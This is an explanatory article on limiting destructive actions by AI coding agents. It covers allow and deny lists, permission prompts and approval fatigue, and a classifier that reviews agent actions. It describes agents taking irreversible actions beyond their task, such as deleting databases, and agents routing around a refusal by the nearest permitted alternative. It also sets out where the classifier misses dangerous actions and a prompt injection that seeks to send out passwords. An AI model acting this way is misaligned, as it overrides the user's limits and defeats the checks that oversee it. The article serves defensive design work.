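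Ana needs to know how many harmless programs a strict checker would block, and the theory offers little help. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that when no algorithm can decide a policy, every guard that lets no violation through also excludes infinitely many permitted outputs. Longer rules don't remove the problem, since Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out a harmless program of about *n* bits. But the excluded programs could all be ones that nobody would want to run. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to defeat the checker and wasn't typical of other programs. Random programs are unlike an agent's scripts, so the simulations don't show how often a strict checker would interrupt Ana.

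Ana also doesn't need a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle suggests a more modest target, a checkable list that contains everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program. If Ana's agent only has to run her tests and her build, the list can be short.

### New operations appear after the author finishes the list

A denylist reflects what its author knew about the computer on the day it was written. Suppose Ana writes hers in March. In April she installs a photo tool that has its own command for emptying albums. In May her hosting company adds a way to delete old copies of her database over the network. At any time, her agent might also write a script called `tidy.py`, which did not exist when she wrote the list and whose name doesn't reliably indicate what it does. A script of this kind nearly emptied a developer's cloud storage.

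Antivirus makers have maintained a growing list of threats for decades. Marcus Ranum, in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), called this approach "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed. Some analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum thought it absurd to track the longer, faster-growing list of threats when the short list of legitimate programs would do.

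Ranum had made the same mistake in 1994, when he wrote a firewall, a program that controls network traffic. The firewall had to alert administrators to unusual log entries. His first version of the alerts looked for entries he knew to be bad. His second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made a more general case for this approach, which they called "fail-safe defaults" and credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, because designers make mistakes, and a missing permission tends to be noticed sooner than a missing prohibition. If Ana forgets to allow something her agent needs, the harness blocks it and she finds out the same day. But she may not discover that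 she forgot to forbid something until the agent does it and she loses data.

The usual objection to listing permitted operations instead is that nobody can list everything a large organisation needs. Ranum dismissed this, replying that a chief technology officer ought to know roughly what the company's technology is doing. The objection is stronger for agents. Ana uses one partly because it writes new programs, so the harmless operations are as open-ended as the harmful ones. Permitting a programming language's interpreter, for example, lets the agent run any script written in that language. Like Ranum, Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* describes lists of bad things as "fatally flawed" as a main defence, but it supports using them for spot fixes. A few entries blocking the standard commands for erasing a drive would be one such fix.

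A better reply is to write the list at a level where new entries are rare. To delete Ana's local files, any program she installs must send the kernel one of a small number of requests, such as `unlink`. A rule about those requests applies to the April photo tool and to `tidy.py` even if whoever wrote the rule had never heard of them. It does not apply to the database copies at her hosting company, because her kernel does not control them.

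### Danger depends on facts outside the command

Even if Ana's computer never changed, she would have trouble stating when a single command is safe. Whether `rm -rf cache` does harm depends on what is in the folder and whether a program is writing to it. Most people could add more conditions after a minute's thought.

John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this the qualification problem. His example was a rule about crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to use, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". McCarthy also imagined giving a river-crossing puzzle to a man who proposes using a bridge. If the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. He then objects to the intended solution because the boat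 might leak, or a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy did not try to finish the list of conditions. He proposed a rule of conjecture, circumscription, under which a reasoner assumes that nothing prevents the boat from working unless the known facts imply that something does. Adapted to deletion, the general rule might read

(∀*z* ¬endangers(*z*, *a*, *s*)) → safe(*a*, *s*),

which means that an action *a* is safe in situation *s* if no circumstance *z* makes it dangerous. Circumscription supplies the left-hand side by assuming that the only dangerous circumstances are those that follow from what the reasoner already knows. In ordinary logic, a new fact can never cancel a valid conclusion. Here it can, so if the agent finds a receipt in `cache`, it has to withdraw the conclusion that deleting the folder is safe.

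This is close to how people reason, and it means the author doesn't have to mention sea monsters. But the conclusion is only as good as the facts behind it, as McCarthy acknowledged. An agent that deletes a home directory by mistake also knew of no problem and so assumed there was none. McCarthy noted that a program could act on its conjecture immediately or first look for facts that might change the plan. When a deletion can't be undone, looking first is usually worth the few seconds it takes.

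Contracts have a similar problem. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people hardly ever write one. The parties can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they foresee takes time and money. Some facts can't go into a contract because a court could not observe or verify them. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

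Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, the scores designers use to train AI systems, but their reasoning applies equally to a denylist. They borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would still walk around the vase, because human contracts also contain implied terms, which come from law, custom and the wish to keep one's job.

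Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer who cannot write everything down can try to build a system that fills the gaps from outside norms, as a person does. They don't think designers could do this by writing the norms into the system, because the norms vary too much. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, the vase may not matter, unless the patients consider it sacred.

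An agent that understands such norms well would know that "free up some space" isn't permission to delete Ana's only photographs of her children. But it could still lack facts about the disk, and several of the worst reported losses happened because an agent was wrong about what a path referred to.

### Harmless steps can add up to harm

Two actions can be dangerous together even if each would be acceptable alone. Suppose Ana has one backup of `orders.db`. On Monday the agent needs space on the backup disk, so it overwrites that backup with an archive of product images. No orders are lost, because the original is still there. On Friday it deletes the original to free space on the laptop, which would be reasonable if the backup still existed.

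| Day | Effect | Copies of the orders left | Rule that judges each action alone | Rule that remembers Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Overwrites the backup | One | Allows | Allows, and records that the backup is gone |
| Friday | Deletes the original | None | Allows | Refuses |

Adding more memoryless rules doesn't help unless Ana forbids one of the two steps altogether. The rule in the last column works because it keeps a record. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what rules of this sort can do in general. It considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

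Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some particular bad thing never happens. If a run *σ* violates a safety property *Γ*, there is a step *i* by which the violation is already final, whatever comes next:

*σ* ∉ *Γ* → ∃*i* ∀*τ*: *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *Γ*.

Here *σ*[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of the run, and *τ* for any continuation. Ana's backup rule qualifies because once both copies are gone, no later step by the agent can bring the orders back. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this ban with two states, "no file read" and "file read", and block all messages in the second.

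Schneider's result therefore means that a monitor can catch harm from a combination of steps, provided that the monitor keeps a record of the earlier steps, as some programmed policies for agents do. But somebody first has to identify the combination and every action that could serve as one of its steps. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the rule's author must include them all. Ana would likewise have to include every way to overwrite a backup, so she again faces the problem of new operations.

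A monitor can't enforce some other policies even if their author knows every operation. Whether the agent's output reveals a secret can depend on what the output would have been if the secret were different, and a monitor observes only the run that took place. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) concludes that some restrictions on an agent's purpose are beyond what its guardrails can enforce, for a related reason. A monitor also can't guarantee that a required event will eventually happen. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. A gate that checks actions before they run can't reverse a payment already sent, and if it blocks payments instead, it also blocks those that would have been confirmed.

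A stricter rule can sometimes replace one that a monitor cannot enforce. Ana could forbid the agent from sending any message after it reads the customer file, which would prevent some leaks but also block many useful emails. Schneider noted that the extreme version of this approach is a policy that permits no runs.

### A refused agent may look for the nearest permitted alternative

The arguments so far would apply to any program. A further, theoretical argument concerns systems that pursue a goal. When such a system cannot take the action it ranks highest, it takes the best one that remains, which may be almost the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI that wants to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it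 plans to use cocaine instead. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it starts to design a new one.

The system maximises a function *U*ᵢ and arrives at an unwanted plan *X*ᵢ. The programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which gives *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ. The new best plan may look acceptable for a while. But when the system becomes able to consider more options, it can choose a plan that resembles *X*ᵢ and differs just enough to avoid the penalty. If Ana tells such an agent to free 10 GB and forbids it to delete photographs, it might shrink them all to thumbnails. McCarthy's dunce likewise keeps finding new proposals because each exclusion removes only one idea.

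Arbital gives three conditions for the problem: the system must search for ways to reach a goal, there must be too many options for anyone to check them all, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre square can examine all nine squares and confirm that no other square works almost like the centre. An ordinary computer allows far too many operations for a designer to check each one.

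A reader called Paul commented on the page that the argument shows only that one design is bad. He wrote that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a goal and then patch it with penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky answered that other designs would probably involve a similar search. Today's agents fit the theory loosely, since after a refusal they sometimes try another route to the same result and sometimes stop and tell the user.

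The theory affects how a rule should be tested. A developer might take logs from an agent that ran without restrictions, apply the rule to each logged action, and count the dangerous actions it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. These counts measure the trade-off between the two errors for a fixed set of proposed actions. Ray shows that they may not predict how the rule performs in use, because a block changes what the agent proposes next and those later proposals are not in the logs. The developer has to run the agent again with the rule switched on.

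### What is impossible and what is only expensive

Rice's theorem and Schneider's result are proven, so better engineering won't remove the limits they set. Nobody will build a checker that reads any program and always decides correctly whether it deletes a given file, and no monitor that can only stop a program will guarantee that a promised confirmation arrives. However, the difficulties with new tools, missing facts and alternative routes depend on how much the agent can do, so a developer can reduce them by limiting what it can do.

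Suppose Ana's agent had only three tools: one to list the photographs in one folder, one to add a caption, and one to make a resized copy under a new name. She could check that none of them can remove or replace an original. Her list would then be complete for that agent until someone added a fourth tool.

Writing a policy quickly becomes more work as agents become more capable. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that monitors agents' actions at the operating-system level. The policy for its experiments took 24 rules, seven of them only for protecting secrets, along with numerous allowlists and exemptions for particular paths. *Tether* calls writing such a policy "tedious and error-prone". But the engine's users can name a state that must never occur, and a language model then tries to prove that the policy rules it out or to find a sequence of steps that leads to it. This doesn't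 contradict Rice's theorem, because the proof concerns one written policy and the search for it is allowed to fail.

Schneider describes a similar arrangement for programs, known as proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even though no general method can find one for every safe program. The supplier therefore has to write programs simple enough for such a proof to be found.

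Ana's real agent has a shell, an interpreter and access to her hosting account, and she wants it to keep all three. Her list will have gaps she can't find in advance. When no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy has been violated, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends writing the policy on the assumption that whatever enforces it will make errors. For `orders.db`, that means keeping a copy where the agent has no write access.

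## Allowing only approved actions and asking the user about the rest

Ana can write an allowlist of the commands she wants her agent to run, even though she can't list every command that might delete her orders. The harness runs the commands on the allowlist and either refuses any others or asks her about them. The protection depends on keeping the entries narrow and on someone reading the questions.

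### How an allowlist grows

Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, which it normally runs without asking. Ana can add her own rules by hand or from a permission prompt. When the agent proposes `npm test`, one of her options is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". If she chooses it, Claude Code saves the rule for that project and applies it in later sessions. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show the user everything the rule would allow.

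Claude Code matches commands to allow rules more strictly than to deny rules. If a command starts by setting an unfamiliar variable, as in `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/`, a deny rule for `rm` still matches it, but an allow rule for `rm` does not.

An allowlist can be too narrow. In *Terminal allow list doesn't work?*, a thread on Google's forum, an Antigravity user had allowed `gradlew`, a script that builds software, but the agent kept asking for permission to run it. The agent didn't always write the command the same way, and each variation needed its own entry.

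### From asking about most actions to asking about almost none

The table shows how each of Claude Code's main permission modes would treat three actions in Ana's project if she had written no rules and was not using the sandbox.

| Permission mode | Edit a page of the shop | `npm test` | `rm -rf cache` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `acceptEdits` | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| `auto` | Runs | Classifier decides | Classifier decides |
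| `dontAsk` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Runs |

`acceptEdits` also covers deletions in the working directory, so the agent could delete scanned receipts in the shop's folder without asking Ana. Anthropic suggests the mode for people who prefer to review changes afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works for code in Git but not for files that Git doesn't track.

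When a user approves the agent's plan in plan mode, they also choose which mode the agent works in next. If they approve a plan to "clean up the image folder", they therefore won't be asked to approve each deletion unless they choose to review the steps one by one.

Only `dontAsk` blocks actions by default. Anthropic recommends combining it with a list of allowed tools when an agent runs unattended. Ana could allow only `npm test` for a nightly check of her shop. If the agent tried to install a missing package, Claude Code would block it, and she would find out in the morning. But allowing `npm test` also allows whatever the tests do. Bruno Lemos reported losing a live database when an agent ran destructive tests.

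Allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` mode, because Claude Code applies the permission mode before it checks allow rules, and this mode approves almost everything. Claude Code checks deny rules before it applies the mode, so they still work.

Until August 2026, Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and Team plans, and by November auto mode was the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan.

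### Where other agents draw the line

Codex decides whether to ask the user mainly by what an action can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a default in which the agent can edit files and run routine commands in its workspace, but must ask before going further. Codex would therefore normally clear Ana's cache without asking. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues found that 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user if a second model had not reviewed them.

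Codex once had an approval policy called "untrusted", which was closer to a plain allowlist and made Codex ask the user about any command outside a trusted set. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired it in August. OpenAI now offers modes named "Ask for approval", "Auto-review" and "Full access". Cursor, a code editor with an agent, also combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer, which users can guide with plain-English instructions.

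In older versions of Google's Antigravity, one setting switched between the two kinds of list. According to Agentpedia, under "Request Review" the user had to approve every terminal command that wasn't on the allowlist, while under "Always Proceed" every command ran unless it was on the denylist. Newer versions add a choice between "Sandboxed" and "Full access". In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, another thread on Google's forum, a user wanted to stop permission prompts. A reply suggested choosing "Full access" and adding the wildcard `*` to the lists for web access and for commands outside the sandbox, which would make those lists allow everything.

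### Entries that permit nearly anything

A single entry for an interpreter such as Python can remove most of an allowlist's value. If Ana allows `Bash(python *)`, Claude Code in Manual mode will run `python tidy.py` without asking, whatever `tidy.py` contains. She might reasonably add this rule because the agent writes scripts with new names all day and a narrower entry would not stop the questions.

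Many users have made this choice. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. It reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. It is unclear whether the 43% is a share of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If it is a share of all users, almost everyone with an allow rule had a very broad one. Otherwise, about 21% of all users had an interpreter rule. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of internal users who allowed every command beginning with `python`.

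Programs that start other programs cause the same problem. Anthropic advises users to name both programs in the rule, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`, and to put the asterisk after the word that determines what a program does. `Bash(git log *)` only lets the agent read a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` also lets it discard uncommitted work. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode.

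People often choose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of agent users, 13 of 16 participants said they did this, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The study tested a system that limits each such approval to a particular boundary, so that a hurried click can't grant access to a whole tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the usual "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts.

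### What a high approval rate means

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved those too, so the high acceptance rates alone don't establish approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them.

Suppose a fraction *d* of prompts show a dangerous command. If the user refuses a fraction *b* of the dangerous commands and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the approval rate is

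(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *b*).

When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate is almost useless for judging whether users would stop one. If one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command and the user refuses 3% of harmless commands, the user approves 97.0% of prompts when they catch none of the dangerous commands and 96.9% when they catch all of them.

Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything they see. But a user can reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, so the figure doesn't show how closely that user would read a deletion command. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips most prompts.

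### The test with 1,053 people

To measure *b* directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

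| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so 110 would still have passed if each command had needed approval from both.

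Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

A bigger limitation is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Ana might read a command more carefully if it could delete her own orders. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic also chose the test and makes the product that scored highest. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on them, so readers also need the classifier's false-positive rate to interpret the result.

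Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In these sessions, the users' own files and systems were at risk. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users chose their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did.

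None of this shows that a careful person is worse than the classifier. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### What independent studies found

People did considerably better in two independent experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of these overeager actions, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%).

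In the other experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers who saw a conventional prompt blocked 45% of unsafe requests. Sessions in both experiments were short, and between a third and a half of the actions were unsafe. People may review actions reasonably well when danger is common but poorly when it appears once among dozens of routine commands, as it did in Anthropic's test. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

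A survey suggests that inattention is also common in everyday use. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Another interviewee described an agent asking to delete the C: drive, where a prompt gives the user a chance to prevent a loss.

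People who are generally careful may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often did this for at least one type of action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Warning people about erased drives may therefore do little to change how they answer approval prompts.

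Yan also tested whether people do better if they decide in advance. Another 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved overeager actions more often than the people who had set no rules. Of the 29 who saw the request to delete the timesheet, for example, 17 approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so assignment was not fully random, and the experiment doesn't establish why the group with rules did worse.

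### Asking a better question

Users sometimes approve harmful actions because the approval prompt doesn't contain the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, for example showing only `python3 setup.py`.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent later asks to send `report.csv`. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices. Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different prompt.

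| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance. For a deletion, a comparable prompt could show Ana the full path, the number of files, and whether a backup exists, instead of only the command `rm -rf old-scans`.

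The fullest prompt took about 17 seconds longer to answer than the shortest. Over 100 prompts, that adds 28 minutes, so few people would accept the fullest prompt for every command. It is more practical if the harness handles routine cases without asking and shows the prompt only for deletions that could do serious damage.

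## Rules in ordinary language, applied by a second model

Developers often write limits for their agents as sentences, but few of these can be turned into permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files. An automated count suggested that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, and a check by two people indicated that even this was too high. A permission rule can name a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't express "never commit secrets", because whether a commit breaks that rule depends on what the files contain. A language model can try to apply such rules, and Claude Code's auto mode uses one as a classifier that compares the agent's proposed actions with a list of rules in plain English.

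### The route an action takes

Auto mode applies the fixed permission rules first, so a command covered by a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, runs without review by the classifier. Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as one for every `python` command, because they would let too many commands skip that review. Anthropic based its list of these broad rules on real-world use and acknowledged that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin later found a common program missing from it.

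Narrow allow rules can also permit more than intended. Anthropic warns that such a rule can approve a command with a destructive argument without the classifier checking it. An optional setting sends every shell command to the classifier, except removals of critical paths, which have their own check. Each command then takes a little longer.

If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working directory. Anthropic allows these edits because users can review them through version control, though that doesn't help if the agent overwrites a file that Git isn't tracking. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

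In the first of two stages, the classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading.

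When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the name of the matching rule and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, unattended sessions ended at either limit because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic, by November Claude Code instead refused the action and let the agent keep working. It also refuses an action if the classifier gives no usable answer.

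### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool output.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by, for example, claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It withholds tool output because prompt injections arrive there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the shop's passwords to a web address "for validation". Even without the file, the classifier's input includes the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which Ana never requested.

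Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the explanations and the tool output, but the classifier then did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool output, it can lack facts about an action's target. If the agent looks up a job's number and then cancels that job, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from the lookup or the agent made it up. When the agent runs a script that was already in the project, such as a `tidy.py` that Ana wrote last year, the classifier may see only the command that starts it. If the agent wrote the script itself, the text is in a tool call, and the classifier is instructed to judge what the script would do.

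In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with `make clean`, which runs whatever cleanup steps a project's Makefile lists. It removes generated files in one project, and the source code and Git history in another. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a protected file, each paired with a harmless task that uses the same command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The figure fell to 6.9% when they replaced the classifier with a reviewer that was also shown what the command had changed in a trial run. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were closer, at 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with the reviewer.

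Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their figures don't measure Anthropic's default setup. But the same model reviewed the commands in both conditions, which suggests that the extra information caused the difference in results. Making the reviewer more suspicious worked less well than giving it that information. In their own harness, a version without the trial run caught more of the harmful commands than auto mode but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when the trial run was included.

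### What the classifier blocks

In March 2026, auto mode had "more than twenty" default block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups.

| Group | Examples of blocked actions |
|---|---|
| Destroying or exfiltrating data | Force-pushing over a project's history; mass-deleting files in cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging; changing the agent's own permission settings |
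| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code copied from an outside project; searching stored credentials for one that works |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing software to live users; changing shared jobs that the agent didn't create |

The agent may also read passwords from `.env` and send each one to the service it belongs to, in addition to the exceptions for packages the project already lists and jobs the agent created itself.

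Users can edit the rules and exceptions, which Anthropic specifies are "prose, not regex or tool patterns". An exception or the user's explicit request can lift a soft block, but nothing the user says in the conversation can lift a hard block. The only built-in hard block concerns sending data outside, so a user can override every default rule against deletion.

The published exceptions also include "local file operations in your working directory", but one of the block rules covers irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Ana's scanned receipts are in her working directory and predate the session, so both the exception and the block rule apply. Exceptions override soft blocks, so on a literal reading the agent could delete the receipts. The full rules, which Claude Code can print, may be more precise than this summary.

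Customising the list can accidentally remove existing protections. If Ana writes a soft block to protect `orders.db` but leaves out the entry `"$defaults"`, her rule replaces all of Anthropic's soft blocks, including those about force-pushing and cloud storage.

These rules form another denylist, but its entries describe meanings instead of commands. One sentence about mass deletion in cloud storage can cover services and commands its author had never heard of. Anthropic's list has still grown, and its documentation in November 2026 had about 45 entries for blocked actions, though some may combine several rules or cover only part of one. The additions include changing a website's address records, switching off a test that guards a security feature, and deleting files from a shared temporary folder by age. Some entries name exact commands, such as `git reset --hard`, as an ordinary denylist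 does.

Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. In March, the classifier blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. By November, it allowed them by default, although it still checked what the agent was pushing.

### How the classifier handles "clean up old branches"

Suppose Ana gives her agent this request, which comes from Anthropic's incident log. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, a read-only action that runs without review. It finds four whose names begin with `old-` and proposes to delete them. In Git, deleting a branch on a server is a kind of push, so if Ana still has her deny rule for `git push`, the harness can refuse the command. Without that rule, the command goes to the classifier.

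The classifier receives Ana's four words and the deletion command, but not the list of branches. The first stage would probably flag the command. The second stage checks whether a block rule matches, then whether an exception applies, and then whether Ana agreed to the action. The deletion matches a rule because the agent didn't create these branches, and no exception covers it, so the decision depends on whether Ana agreed.

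Anthropic's answer in this case is to block the command, because the request is vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. The classifier's instructions require it to find that the user authorised the action itself, not just that the action serves the user's goal. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

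The table applies Anthropic's rules about consent to other things Ana might say.

| Ana's message | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You can delete branches" | Delete `old-banner` on the server | Blocked, because she named no branch |
| "Can we get rid of `old-banner`?" | Delete `old-banner` on the server | Probably blocked, because she asked a question |
| "Delete `old-banner` on the server" | Delete `old-banner` on the server | Allowed |
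| "Delete `old-banner` on the server" | Delete `old-cart` on the server | Blocked, because she named a different branch |
| "Don't push until I've checked the branches" | Delete `old-banner`, after the agent concludes that she has checked | Blocked, because only she can lift the limit |

After the classifier blocks the command, the agent might delete the old local branches instead, or ask Ana which branches she meant. If she did mean the ones on the server, the question is a minor inconvenience. Her consent doesn't make the deletion safe, though. If she names `old-cart` and has forgotten that it holds a colleague's unfinished work, the classifier will probably allow the command.

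### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for each stage when it introduced auto mode.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

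The second stage sees only what the first has flagged, so it can release an action but never catch one that the first stage missed. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the first stage misses and *m*₂ the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second releases. The overall false-negative rate is

*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

The figures for overeager actions give an *m*₂ of about 11%. By the same reasoning, the second stage allowed about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged. This is a worthwhile trade-off for most work, since blocking one harmless action in twelve would make long tasks impractical. But about three-fifths of the final misses were actions that the first stage had flagged correctly.

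The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, not how dangerous it was. Sometimes it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more actions that users had asked for.

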